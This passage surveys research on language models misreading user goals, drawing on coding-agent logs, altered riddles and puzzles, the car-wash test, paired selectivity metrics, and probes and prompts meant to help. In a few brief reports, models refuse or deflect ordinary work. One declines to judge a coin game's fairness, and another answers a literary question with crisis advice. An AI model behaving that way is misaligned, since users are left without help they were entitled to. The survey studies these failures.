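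| Baumann and colleagues, current version | Pushback and interruptions together | 50.2% |

The 41% and the 44% both describe the early data, and they appear to differ mainly in whether interruptions count. The earlier abstract of *SWE-chat* includes them. The comparable figure for the current version is 50.2%, which covers only sessions with Claude Code. The collection has roughly tripled in size, so the increase from 44% may reflect different users and projects as much as any change in the agents.

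None of these figures measures the rate of misreading. Baumann and colleagues count failure reports as pushback, along with corrections and rejections, and a developer may report that "the test still fails" even when the agent understood the task. Users also change their minds, and a reviewer could easily mistake a new wish for a correction. Baumann and colleagues classified users as mind changers in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and in 8.0% of the others. Tang and colleagues' much lower figure of 0.051 episodes per command-line turn comes from a stricter method, which can also group several objections into one episode.

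Reading individual sessions reveals more about what went wrong. Baumann and colleagues had a model rate each session's success from 0 to 100, then inspected the 50 lowest-rated sessions by hand. The two most common problems were users interrupting the agent before it had delivered anything meaningful, and agents producing work entirely unrelated to the request. Unrelated work is a strong sign of misreading, although a reviewer would still have to check that the request had reached the agent intact.

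### What users never mention

Pushback appears in a log only if the user notices the problem and mentions it in the chat. A developer who gets the wrong design might delete it or rewrite it by hand without saying so. The user in the invoice example might see the agent's report of passing tests, thank it, and discover only at Friday's demo, after the log has ended, that the first export is still slow. Tang and colleagues expect logs to capture broken rules and overreach more fully than small bugs that developers quietly fix in the editor, so the shares in their table partly reflect which failures people complain about.

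Commit records can reveal some silent rejections. In SWE-chat, only 59.4% of agent-written code survived into commits, and the largest loss was code that developers chose not to commit. Some of that code probably solved the wrong problem, but developers also discard experiments and correct code they no longer need.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failures whether or not the user had complained. They took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Three language models tagged each conversation with signals such as "intent missed" or "user expresses frustration". Claude Opus 4.6 then read a summary of the tags, but not the conversation, and decided whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted.

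It found failures in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations. In 79% of these, the failures were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% had visible failures, and 9% had both kinds. One type of invisible failure, which Potts and Sudhof call a silent mismatch, closely matches goal misinterpretation. The model pursues a different goal from the user's, but its reply is plausible enough that neither side notices. This was one of the three most common types, each of which was more frequent than all the visible failures combined, so silent mismatches occurred in more than 7,632 conversations.

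The 79% needs careful interpretation because users sent only one message in 63% of the conversations, so they had no later turn to object. In longer conversations, invisible failures made up only 50% of failures. A user who leaves after one answer might be disappointed, but might also have got what they needed.

The judgements also rest mainly on agreement between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on failure in 94% of test conversations, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was only 0.62 when they judged directly from the conversations. Two judges who read the same short summary will agree more often, even if its tags are wrong. Kappa for the tags themselves was 0.55 on whether the reply had missed the user's intent and just 0.20 on whether the model had made a silent assumption.

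The models in WildChat are also old. To see if the pattern persists, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and silent mismatches remained among the most common types of failure. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw the new replies, so this is weak evidence about users. The lower failure rate is more informative, though it depends on the same method of judging.

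Tang and colleagues reject suspected misreadings that nobody complained about, which removed about 2,700 claims of misread intention from their data. Some of those may have been real misreadings that the developer missed. Potts and Sudhof can count such cases as invisible failures, so they can find misreadings that Tang and colleagues would miss, but they risk mistaking a model's judgement for the user's. Tang and colleagues' method is better for compiling examples that readers can be confident in. Their rates are best read as rates of visible failures, because there is no way to tell from the logs how many others went unnoticed.

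Pushback from users may be easier to use for finding misreadings in coding than in many other fields. Among the ten most common subjects in WildChat, Potts and Sudhof found that visible failure was most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test what they receive. Silent mismatches were more closely associated with creative writing and, to a lesser extent, design. A company that monitors complaints about a writing assistant should therefore expect to miss more misreadings than one that monitors a coding agent. It can compensate by reviewing a random sample of conversations without complaints and asking some of those users what they wanted, although researchers who work from old public logs usually can't ask users.

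### When an answer key replaces the user

Benchmarks don't rely on users to point out errors, because they come with reference answers or scoring rules. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) classified the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets covering mathematics, medicine, coding and other subjects. They sampled about 7,000 failed answers and had a language model identify the first major error in each, usually with the help of a reference answer or other models' correct answers. They then grouped the errors into 17 main categories, which they call ErrorAtlas.

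"Specification misinterpretation" accounted for 11.5% of the errors, second only to missing a required element, at 15.56%. It appeared in 27 of the datasets and 70 of the models, so the problem isn't confined to a few weak systems. Its share depends heavily on the test, and was only 6% on three difficult benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. These are shares of wrong answers to prepared questions, so they can't be compared directly with the 26.95% from coding sessions.

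The category also doesn't match goal misinterpretation very closely. It includes badly formatted inputs, and one of its examples looks more like faulty historical reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 was given a passage from a 1931 speech in which Stalin said that Russia's backwardness had led to repeated beatings by foreign powers, and had to choose the later foreign policy decision that the passage best supported. It correctly identified the task and compared all ten options, but chose the launch of Sputnik instead of the correct answer, the creation of the Warsaw Pact.

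An example listed under missing elements looks much more like a misreading. The question was "what does tasmar contain", and the reference answer listed the drug's active and inactive ingredients. GPT-4o named only the active ingredient, then explained what the drug treats, how it works and why doctors monitor patients who take it, none of which the question had asked. Anyone who uses Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' categories to look for misread questions should therefore also search the answers with missing elements.

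## When familiar wording triggers the wrong task

GPT-4o's reply about Tasmar reads like a standard drug profile. Many short questions about a drug call for a profile, and the model may have answered one of those instead of the question about ingredients. A task template is a common kind of task, with its usual answer, that familiar wording triggers whether or not it fits the request.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a reworded version of a common school problem. In the original, a boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water travels for eight hours down a river flowing at 3 km/h, and the pupil has to work out how long the return takes. The boat covers 144 km downstream at 18 km/h, then returns against the current at 12 km/h, which takes twelve hours. In the reworded version, the boat spends the eight hours "drifting", so it moves only as fast as the water,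 covers 24 km and can return in two hours. OpenAI's o1 model still answered twelve hours.

The error starts when a problem's wording resembles a common task, here a trip down a river and back. The model takes up that task and its usual method, which is to add the current one way and subtract it the other. o1 did not account for the detail that didn't fit. It made the same error when the researchers wrote "floating" instead, but it detected the change when they used both words together. A stronger cue may therefore be enough to stop a model from defaulting to the familiar task.

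A model can also explain away a detail that doesn't fit the familiar problem. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered a puzzle about three ants on the corners of a triangle. Normally each ant picks a direction at random, and the probability that any collide is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so none collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4, and one stated that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The puzzle's wording is partly to blame, because a careful reader could take it for a slip.

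Another of their examples is harder to excuse. In a well-known riddle, the safest room for a condemned man is the one with lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. When the researchers changed this to "3 days", a model still gave the usual answer, falsely claiming that lions would most likely be dead after three days without food.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested this kind of error in both models and people. The researchers, who work at Princeton University, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the plain answer became the right one. In their main example, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday. Three days after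 Friday is Monday, so there is no puzzle left to solve. (The version they actually used in the test has him arrive on Sunday and stay one night.)

Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. The researchers asked each question in a separate conversation and told the model to give one answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also recruited 100 adults, who each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper with no time limit.

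| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models, correct answers | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People, correct answers | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models, answers that used a trick | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People, answers that used a trick | 63.3% | 11.6% |

When models got altered riddles wrong, 90.8% of the errors came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. One riddle asks how many bananas you can eat on an empty stomach. The answer is one, because after that your stomach is no longer empty. The altered version asks about a completely full stomach, so the answer is none.

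The scoring was fairly generous. A model could still get credit for saying the horse was named Sunday, as long as the cowboy left on the day Monday, because that story fits the altered question. The gap between the models' scores on real and altered riddles was larger under stricter scoring, which accepted only the intended answer.

The table makes the comparison between people and models look more even than it was. Each person saw a mixture of real and altered riddles and could notice that some had plain answers, while the models saw each question on its own. The researchers also discarded eight answers because the person already knew the riddle, whereas the models had probably seen many of the riddles in training. The human results are good evidence that ordinary readers can find the answers to the altered questions, but weaker evidence that people reason more flexibly in general.

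### Remembering the riddle

To test whether the models had memorised the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each one and asked them to continue it word for word. The last column of this table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost exactly.

| Model | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
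| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the original versions. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of answering the altered version correctly were 24% lower. One would expect this if the models were retrieving the old answer. This is still a correlation, though, and the riddles that models remember best may also be the ones whose wording most strongly suggests a trick.

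Recalling many riddles doesn't make the error inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered 86.0% of the altered questions correctly, compared with 34.6% for Opus. Among the other eight models, the three that recalled the fewest riddles did best on the altered ones. Someone who chose a model by its score on the real riddles could easily have picked Opus, which had the highest score on those and the lowest on the altered versions.

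### What other altered puzzles add

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 famous puzzles and tested eleven models. The models solved nearly all the original puzzles, but the best of them, OpenAI's o3, solved only 59.73% of the variants. The researchers also broke down the reasoning of five smaller, openly available models to see where it failed. The faulty starting points were most often claims the evidence didn't support or assumptions the puzzle never stated. This suggests many errors began before any difficult deduction.

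They then tried a longer prompt, telling the models to read the problem twice, use no memorised solutions, and check at the end that they had answered the actual question. Accuracy rose for all five smaller models, by between 4.7 and 10.1 percentage points. The best of them, Qwen, went from 49.7% to 56.4%, so it still failed on more than two in five variants.

Yan and colleagues built a larger collection, RoR-Bench, with 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, all in Chinese. They told the people writing the altered versions to make each problem require a completely different method, not just change its numbers. Average scores on the text problems were about 52 percentage points lower for the altered versions than for the originals. Part of that drop reflects the researchers' deliberate choice of original problems that leading models handled well.

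RoR-Bench also includes problems with no solution, such as finding which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows on a windy day. No model identified more than 15% of the unsolvable text problems as such. The same failure could cause trouble in ordinary work, for example when someone asks which of four suppliers meets a list of requirements and none of them does.

### Are these just trick questions?

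People rarely write near-copies of famous puzzles except to catch someone out, so if a request differs from a standard problem by one word, that word may be a typo, and a helpful reader might correct it without comment. Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the models that the problems contained no errors and that they should follow the literal meaning strictly. Scores on the altered problems improved but remained about 47 points below scores on the originals.

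The instruction to read literally also did some harm, cutting Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.90% to 44.43%. The model misread one ordinary question, refusing to decide whether a coin game was fair because the problem didn't define "fair".

Brain teasers catch people too, and models may also fail because they expect normal questions. Yan and colleagues therefore showed nine of the models five other altered problems with their solutions before asking the real question. Scores rose by about 10 points on average, but a gap of more than 30 points remained. So neither a warning nor examples were enough, at least for models from early 2025. These experiments don't show how often task templates cause trouble in everyday requests, because the researchers built every problem to trigger one.

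There is also a reasonable argument for looking for a trick. A person who asks "How is that possible?" implies that something seems impossible, so a hearer who assumes, as Grice described, that the question has a point will look for a hidden difficulty. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence, that looking for a trick is statistically sensible because riddle-like questions nearly always have one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether the question they were given needed such a search.

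Their reply is convincing when the wording settles the answer, as it does with the full stomach, but less so when the altered question is strange. In one of the *PHANTOM RECALL* variants, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The usual solution is that the river is frozen, but the heat rules that out. The official answer is that the dog is bald. A model that misses this may have recited the old solution, but many people would miss it too. The researchers later rewrote 43 variants to limit the possible answers, and turned this one into a choice between the two explanations.

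### Whether more reasoning helps

Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, so the models did not work through each problem at length before replying. The same models might do better with more time.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Yan and colleagues tested two models on the altered text problems with and without long reasoning. With it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 26.83% to 25.06%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 21.39% to 23.80%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report a much larger benefit from "thinking", 59.73% against 29.53%, but they compared two different models, o3 and GPT-4o, so other differences between the models could account for some of the gap.

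Newer models give some reason for optimism. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on well-known probability paradoxes and reworded versions of them. The models that didn't reason step by step before answering did worst on the reworded versions. This is also a comparison between different models. Most of the reworded paradoxes kept the original answer, so the main difficulty was recognising the same problem in different wording.

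The exception was an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three doors and the host then opens another that has no prize behind it. Several models recommended switching to the remaining door, which is correct in the classic problem but wrong in the altered one.

### Familiar readings of Shakespeare

Literary questions can cause the same error without any arithmetic or logic. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 236 questions written by specialists in language, literature and philosophy. It found that models often gave a familiar interpretation without checking it against the words of the question.

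One question quotes Othello's speech beginning "Excellent wretch!" and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. Jealousy is the usual subject of essays on the play, but Othello makes this speech before he suspects anything, and "wretch" was then a term of endearment, so a good answer has to reject the premise. A polished essay on jealousy would do what the question literally asks but mislead a student who wanted to understand the speech.

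Another question presents Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot. The human assessors gave all 17 answers zero because none adequately explained how the new style changed the speech's meaning and turned it into parody. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice. Caution about suicide is generally sensible, but here it replaced the literary analysis the user had asked for.

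These answers can be hard to catch because they stay on the subject. On questions with misleading premises or deliberately altered wording, GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, gave the models an average of 85.1% for relevance but only 22.4% for covering the points in the expert's answer. Not all the low marks come from task templates. A model may not know what "wretch" meant to Shakespeare's audience, or it may notice that someone has rewritten Hamlet's speech but explain the parody poorly.

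A similar error in medicine could do more harm. *MedEinst* (2026) tested whether models would abandon a likely diagnosis when subtle details pointed to a different one. Larger models did so no more reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than less capable models at ordinary diagnosis, but it more often kept the likely diagnosis despite the contrary details, at a rate of 60.90%.

### The same error in ordinary work

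The following examples are invented. A manager pastes a table of sales figures and a paragraph from a quarterly report, and writes: "Please review this paragraph against the table. Legal has already approved the wording." The paragraph gives sales growth as 14%, but the table shows 4%. The model returns a smoother paragraph that still gives the growth as 14%.

People who paste in a paragraph and ask for a review often want it edited, so models usually respond by rewriting it. Here the table shows that the manager wanted the figures checked, and the remark about Legal shows that the wording should stay. The rewrite leaves the mistake in place and discards wording the lawyers had approved.

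A user asks, "Can you translate this recipe for my American cousin? She reads Italian, but she only has cups and spoons." The model translates the recipe into fluent English but leaves every quantity in grams. The cousin could already read the Italian, and she still can't measure the ingredients with what she has. The user was using "translate" loosely to ask for converted measurements, as the second sentence of the request made clear.

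A tenant uploads an old lease and a new one and asks for a summary of the new lease, adding, "I've lived here for six years, so I only need to know what's different." The model summarises the whole new lease. The summary may be accurate and include every change, but the tenant still has to compare the documents to find out which terms are new.

Each of these requests contains an ordinary detail, not a trick, that rules out the usual response. Coding agents can make a related mistake when they treat a question about a design as permission to change it. The section on scope covers that mistake.

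### Which details did the answer need?

A reader can check for a task template by listing the details of the request and crossing them out one at a time. If the same answer would still make sense without a detail, the model may have ignored that detail.

For the manager's request, the list might look like this:

| Detail of the request | Would the rewrite survive without it? | Should it have mattered? |
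|---|---|---|
| The paragraph | No | Yes |
| The sales table | Yes | Yes |
| Legal has approved the wording | Yes | Yes |
| "Please" | Yes | No |

The two rows that read "Yes" twice show the problem. The check also works on the altered cowboy riddle. The explanation that his horse's name is Friday would fit any departure day and any length of stay, while "Three days after Friday is Monday" depends on the arrival day, the length of stay and the departure day.

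An answer can mention a detail without using it. If the model had introduced its rewrite with "I've kept the tone that Legal approved", it would have acknowledged the approval but still ignored what the approval meant. The reader should also look for places where the answer corrects the request without saying so, as one model did with the ants. The correction may be right, but the user should get the chance to confirm it.

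If the list leaves room for doubt, the user can delete a detail from the request and run both versions several times. If the replies stay essentially the same, that suggests the model wasn't using the detail. (The next section develops this into paired tests, including a well-known question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash.) When the model has missed something important, the user can restate it and spell out what follows from it: "Legal has approved the wording, so check the numbers and don't edit the text."

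## Testing whether the goal shaped the answer

In February 2026 a question about washing a car spread across social media. The user wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask, "Should I walk or drive?" They should drive, because the car has to be there. The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking.

The assistants seem to have applied a task template for short trips. They advised walking, which is sensible for most errands 50 metres away. But the user wanted a clean car, and anyone who follows the advice will arrive without the car.

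For its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, the company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials. Some people objected that humans would fail too, so the company gave 10,000 people the same choice between "drive" and "walk". Of these, 71.5% correctly chose to drive. That is a better rate than 48 of the models achieved, but more than a quarter of people still got it wrong.

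*BrainBench* (2026) is a collection of brainteasers created in response to the objection that one question can't show how widely models fail. One question also can't show why a model succeeds.

### Why "drive" proves little

A model might answer "drive" because it has taken into account that the car must be at the car wash, or because it favours driving whenever someone offers that choice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separate these possibilities by asking a second question, in which the user is going to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The user no longer needs the car, so a model that was following the user's goal should now recommend walking, while one that favours driving regardless will recommend driving again.

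This is a paired test. Li and colleagues call the version where the hidden constraint applies Active, and the version without it Removed. They ask each version several times and calculate four quantities:

- **p_A** is the share of Active answers that choose the action the constraint requires, such as driving.
- **p_R** is the share of Removed answers that choose the same action, although nothing requires it any more.
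- **Selectivity** is S = p_A − p_R. It measures how much the model's choice changes when the constraint goes away.
- **Balanced accuracy** is (1 + S)/2, which equals the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions.

If a model always recommends driving, its p_A and p_R are both 1. Its selectivity is therefore 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as a coin toss, even though it would get full marks on the car-wash question. A model that always recommends walking also has a selectivity of 0.

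Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday questions in which the two versions differ by only a few words. One pair changes only "couch" to "lamp", which reverses the better choice because a couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp isn't. At least four of five trained raters had to agree on the better action in each version, and no rater saw both versions of a question in the same round. Ten models then answered every version seven times, choosing between two labelled options.

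| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, so a test with only Active questions would give it a perfect score. But it chose the constrained action in 18% of the answers where no constraint applied. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. It ranks first of the ten models on Active questions and fourth on pairs.

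GPT-5.4 has a good p_A of 0.92, but its p_R of 0.31 lowers its balanced accuracy to about 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only model with higher selectivity than the human raters, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The raters' score is also somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which raters agreed.

A little algebra shows when Active questions give too rosy a picture. Subtracting balanced accuracy from p_A leaves half the difference between the two error rates:

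p_A − (1 + S)/2 = ½ [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

Here p_R is the rate of applying an absent constraint, and 1 − p_A is the rate of missing a real one. If a model makes the first error more often than the second, its Active score exceeds its balanced accuracy. The Active score was higher for all ten models, and the gap was largest for GPT-5.4, at 0.11.

### Missing a constraint and applying an absent one

Balanced accuracy weights the two errors equally, but they often have different consequences. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, while someone who drives there for a gift card still gets the gift card. A cautious adviser might reasonably accept some unnecessary driving to avoid the more serious mistake. Anyone who uses paired scores should therefore look at p_A and p_R separately and decide which error would be worse for their users.

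Li and colleagues sorted the hidden constraints into five kinds, and the two errors are also distributed differently across them. Presence constraints, such as the one in the car-wash question, require an object to be at the destination. In other kinds, for example, the chosen means can't do the job, or the shop is closed. Across the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for presence constraints and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other kinds. When the user asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on their car, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Models applied absent constraints at a similar rate for every kind.

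GPT-5.4's results show how an overall score can hide this weakness. It chose correctly in only 47% of its answers to Active presence questions but 100% of its answers to the other Active questions, so every constraint it missed was of the car-wash kind. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the Active presence questions right.

A larger but less carefully controlled set of 500 prompts gave a similar result. The 14 models tested on it averaged 61.5% on presence constraints and at least 81.7% on every other kind. Models also scored higher when the tempting detail was less prominent, for instance when the car wash was two miles away instead of 50 metres.

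When a model misses a constraint, the user can state it. Li and colleagues added a clause to the couch question saying that the couch was far too heavy to carry, and compared it with an irrelevant clause about the fabric's colour. Across the questions, relevant clauses raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than irrelevant ones did. Models that seldom missed constraints gained little. The user also has to know which fact the model will overlook, and most people wouldn't think to mention that a car wash needs a car.

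### How distance affects the choice

A model that fully understood that the car must be at the car wash would recommend driving whether the distance was 10 metres or 10 kilometres. Li and colleagues tested this with seven models whose weights are public, which let them read the probability each model gave to each answer. They varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

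They scored each answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus the logarithm of the probability of "drive". A score of 0 means the two are equally likely, a positive score means "walk" is more likely, and a negative score means "drive" is more likely. A score of +0.9, for example, means "walk" is about 2.5 times as likely as "drive".

In every model, the preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance. The car-wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve but was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 log-odds, depending on the model. The need for the car therefore pushed the models towards driving, but six of the seven still favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

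GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the exception. It favoured driving at every distance, but its curve still fell as the distance grew. Comparing it with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, shows why it got the answer right:

| Score in log-odds | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee shop 10 m away | +0.9 | +26.7 |
| Average shift for the car wash | −2.5 | −10.1 |
| Sum of the two | −1.6 | +16.6 |
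| Measured score for a car wash 10 m away | −2.1 | +12.8 |

(The sums don't match the measured scores exactly because the shift is an average over all 14 distances.)

The car wash shifted Qwen3-4B's score four times as far as GPT-OSS-120B's, but Qwen3-4B's score initially favoured walking so strongly that the model still recommended it. GPT-OSS-120B's score barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to produce "drive".

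If GPT-OSS-120B answered the car-wash question correctly mainly because of this weak preference, it should do worse on other questions where an object has to be present. It did, scoring 31.7% on presence constraints in the 500-prompt set, the second-lowest result of the 14 models. Judging it by the car-wash question alone would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion.

The sweeps measure the models' immediate inclination, since Li and colleagues read the probabilities without letting the models write anything first. Some of these models might recommend driving after working through the problem. The pattern also describes how the answers vary with distance, not what happens inside the model. A constraint can produce the right answer without overriding every other consideration. When the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service the user needed, five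 of six models chose correctly at every price, although price still affected their scores.

### When a model registers the intent but doesn't act on it

A model can contain information about the user's purpose and still fail to act on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for this failure in messages from people sharing something they have made, such as a birdhouse. Some senders are proud and want recognition, while others want blunt criticism, but models often offer feedback either way.

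Kwon wrote the messages in pairs with identical endings, so that only the opening revealed what the sender wanted. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the sender's intent from the model's internal activity just before it replies. He tested the probe on wordings it had not seen, so that it could not succeed by memorising phrases. It scored 100% in all six models, while a classifier that used only the words in the message scored about 48%, no better than chance.

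Sometimes the sender only implied what they wanted. Describing the work as a birthday present for their mother suggests that they want appreciation, and describing it as a portfolio piece suggests that they want scrutiny. The probe still identified the intent in 87% to 95% of cases, although it was easier to infer from the words alone in these messages.

The models' behaviour was less consistent. Qwen2.5-3B withheld unsolicited feedback from only 65% of the people who wanted recognition. Two other models did so for 57% and 60%, and the remaining three for between 82% and 93%. Kwon therefore found a clear gap between registering an intent and acting on it in three of the six models.

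A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so Kwon also intervened in the models directly. While Qwen2.5-3B was writing its replies, he adjusted its internal activity along a direction associated with wanting recognition. The share of replies that respected the sender's wish rose from 65% to 98%. In a separate check, none of 48 random adjustments of the same size had as large an effect as his.

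This is reasonable evidence that the direction affects the behaviour, but weaker evidence that Kwon found the model's own representation of intent and switched it on. The direction that worked came from a later layer than the one where the probe did best. The adjustment also suppressed criticism that people had asked for. In the two smaller Qwen models, the share of replies that gave it fell from 77% and 80% to 7% and 12%. When Kwon tried the method on people who wanted either support or practical help, random adjustments changed the models' behaviour as much as his chosen one did.

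The messages were mostly templates, and all the models were small by current standards. Kwon also acknowledges that a warm reader might rightly offer gentle feedback to someone who only wanted recognition, so unsolicited feedback isn't always a misreading.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in larger models. It tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with added numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and declining the impossible task in 54.8% of cases. GLM-5.1 did so in 27.1%, and in another 44.0% it identified the problem but went along with the request anyway.

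Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a trap. That figure excludes cases where it recognised the trap and declined, so it exaggerates how rarely the model acts on what it notices. They also selected requests that had already made a model fail, so the scores don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. A more informative follow-up used requests that four of the models had noticed were impossible but complied with anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. The models gave a sound answer in more than 90% of cases, so they seldom lacked the relevant knowledge.

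### Does making the model state the task help?

If a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, one remedy is to make it write down the goal before it answers. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried this on the car-wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jo prompted the model to work through the situation, task, action and result, a framework people often use to prepare for job interviews.

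| What Jo added to the question | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| An expert role | 0 |
| The role and facts about the user, including where the car was parked | 6 |
| The role and the four-step framework | 17 |
| The role, the facts and the framework | 19 |

Jo attributes the improvement to the task step. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task in terms of the person. This fits that explanation, but the experiment tested the four steps together, so it can't show that the task step alone made the difference. It also had no gift-card version, so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would have scored just as well.

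In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tested the framework on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a prompt of about ten lines, the model answered correctly in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat. When Jo put the same framework in an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

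The longer prompt also included an instruction to lead with specifics, which may have caused the model to answer before reasoning. In a separate manual test, the response opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, identified that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Length may therefore matter less than instructions that put the conclusion first. The prompt also had the model play a job candidate, and Jo tested no prompts of intermediate length, so the cause remains uncertain. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the framework either, so its perfect score might be due more to the new model than to the prompt.

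Li and colleagues tested this kind of remedy with pairs, having fixed their analysis in advance. They tried three instructions on each of four models. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be met, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the twelve combinations produced an improvement in selectivity that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Instructing DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by 0.041.

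The models in that experiment already did well on most Active questions, so they had less room to improve than Sonnet 4.5 had on the car wash. But this doesn't fully explain the poor results, because GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the presence constraints before the intervention, and each instruction raised its overall Active accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Listing the conditions also made GPT-5.4 apply absent constraints 4.9 percentage points more often, so its selectivity fell.

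An unpaired test that uses only Active questions can miss the harm an instruction does. Li and colleagues tested another instruction, which asked models to imagine that the main resource or place in the question was unavailable and to check whether their answer would still work. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on Active questions hardly changed, but it applied absent constraints 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

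Wu and colleagues report large gains from telling models to check whether a task is feasible. But they didn't include matching feasible requests, so some of the gain could come from models becoming more likely to object.

For an ordinary user, a precise statement of the goal is a better bet than a general request to consider it. In Kwon's test of Qwen2.5-3B, an explicit description of what the sender wanted raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%. (Agents can also present a plan for the user to check before they act, which a later section covers.)

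### How much to read into the viral question

Researchers interviewed for IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge* think people have read too much into the result. Chris Hay argues that the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" mode switched off, and that models with more room to reason are more likely to answer correctly. Marina Danilevsky sees the question as a test of whether a model can judge what the user intends. She suggests that a wrong answer to a deliberately unclear question shows little. She also says the car-wash question no longer works because models have learned it.

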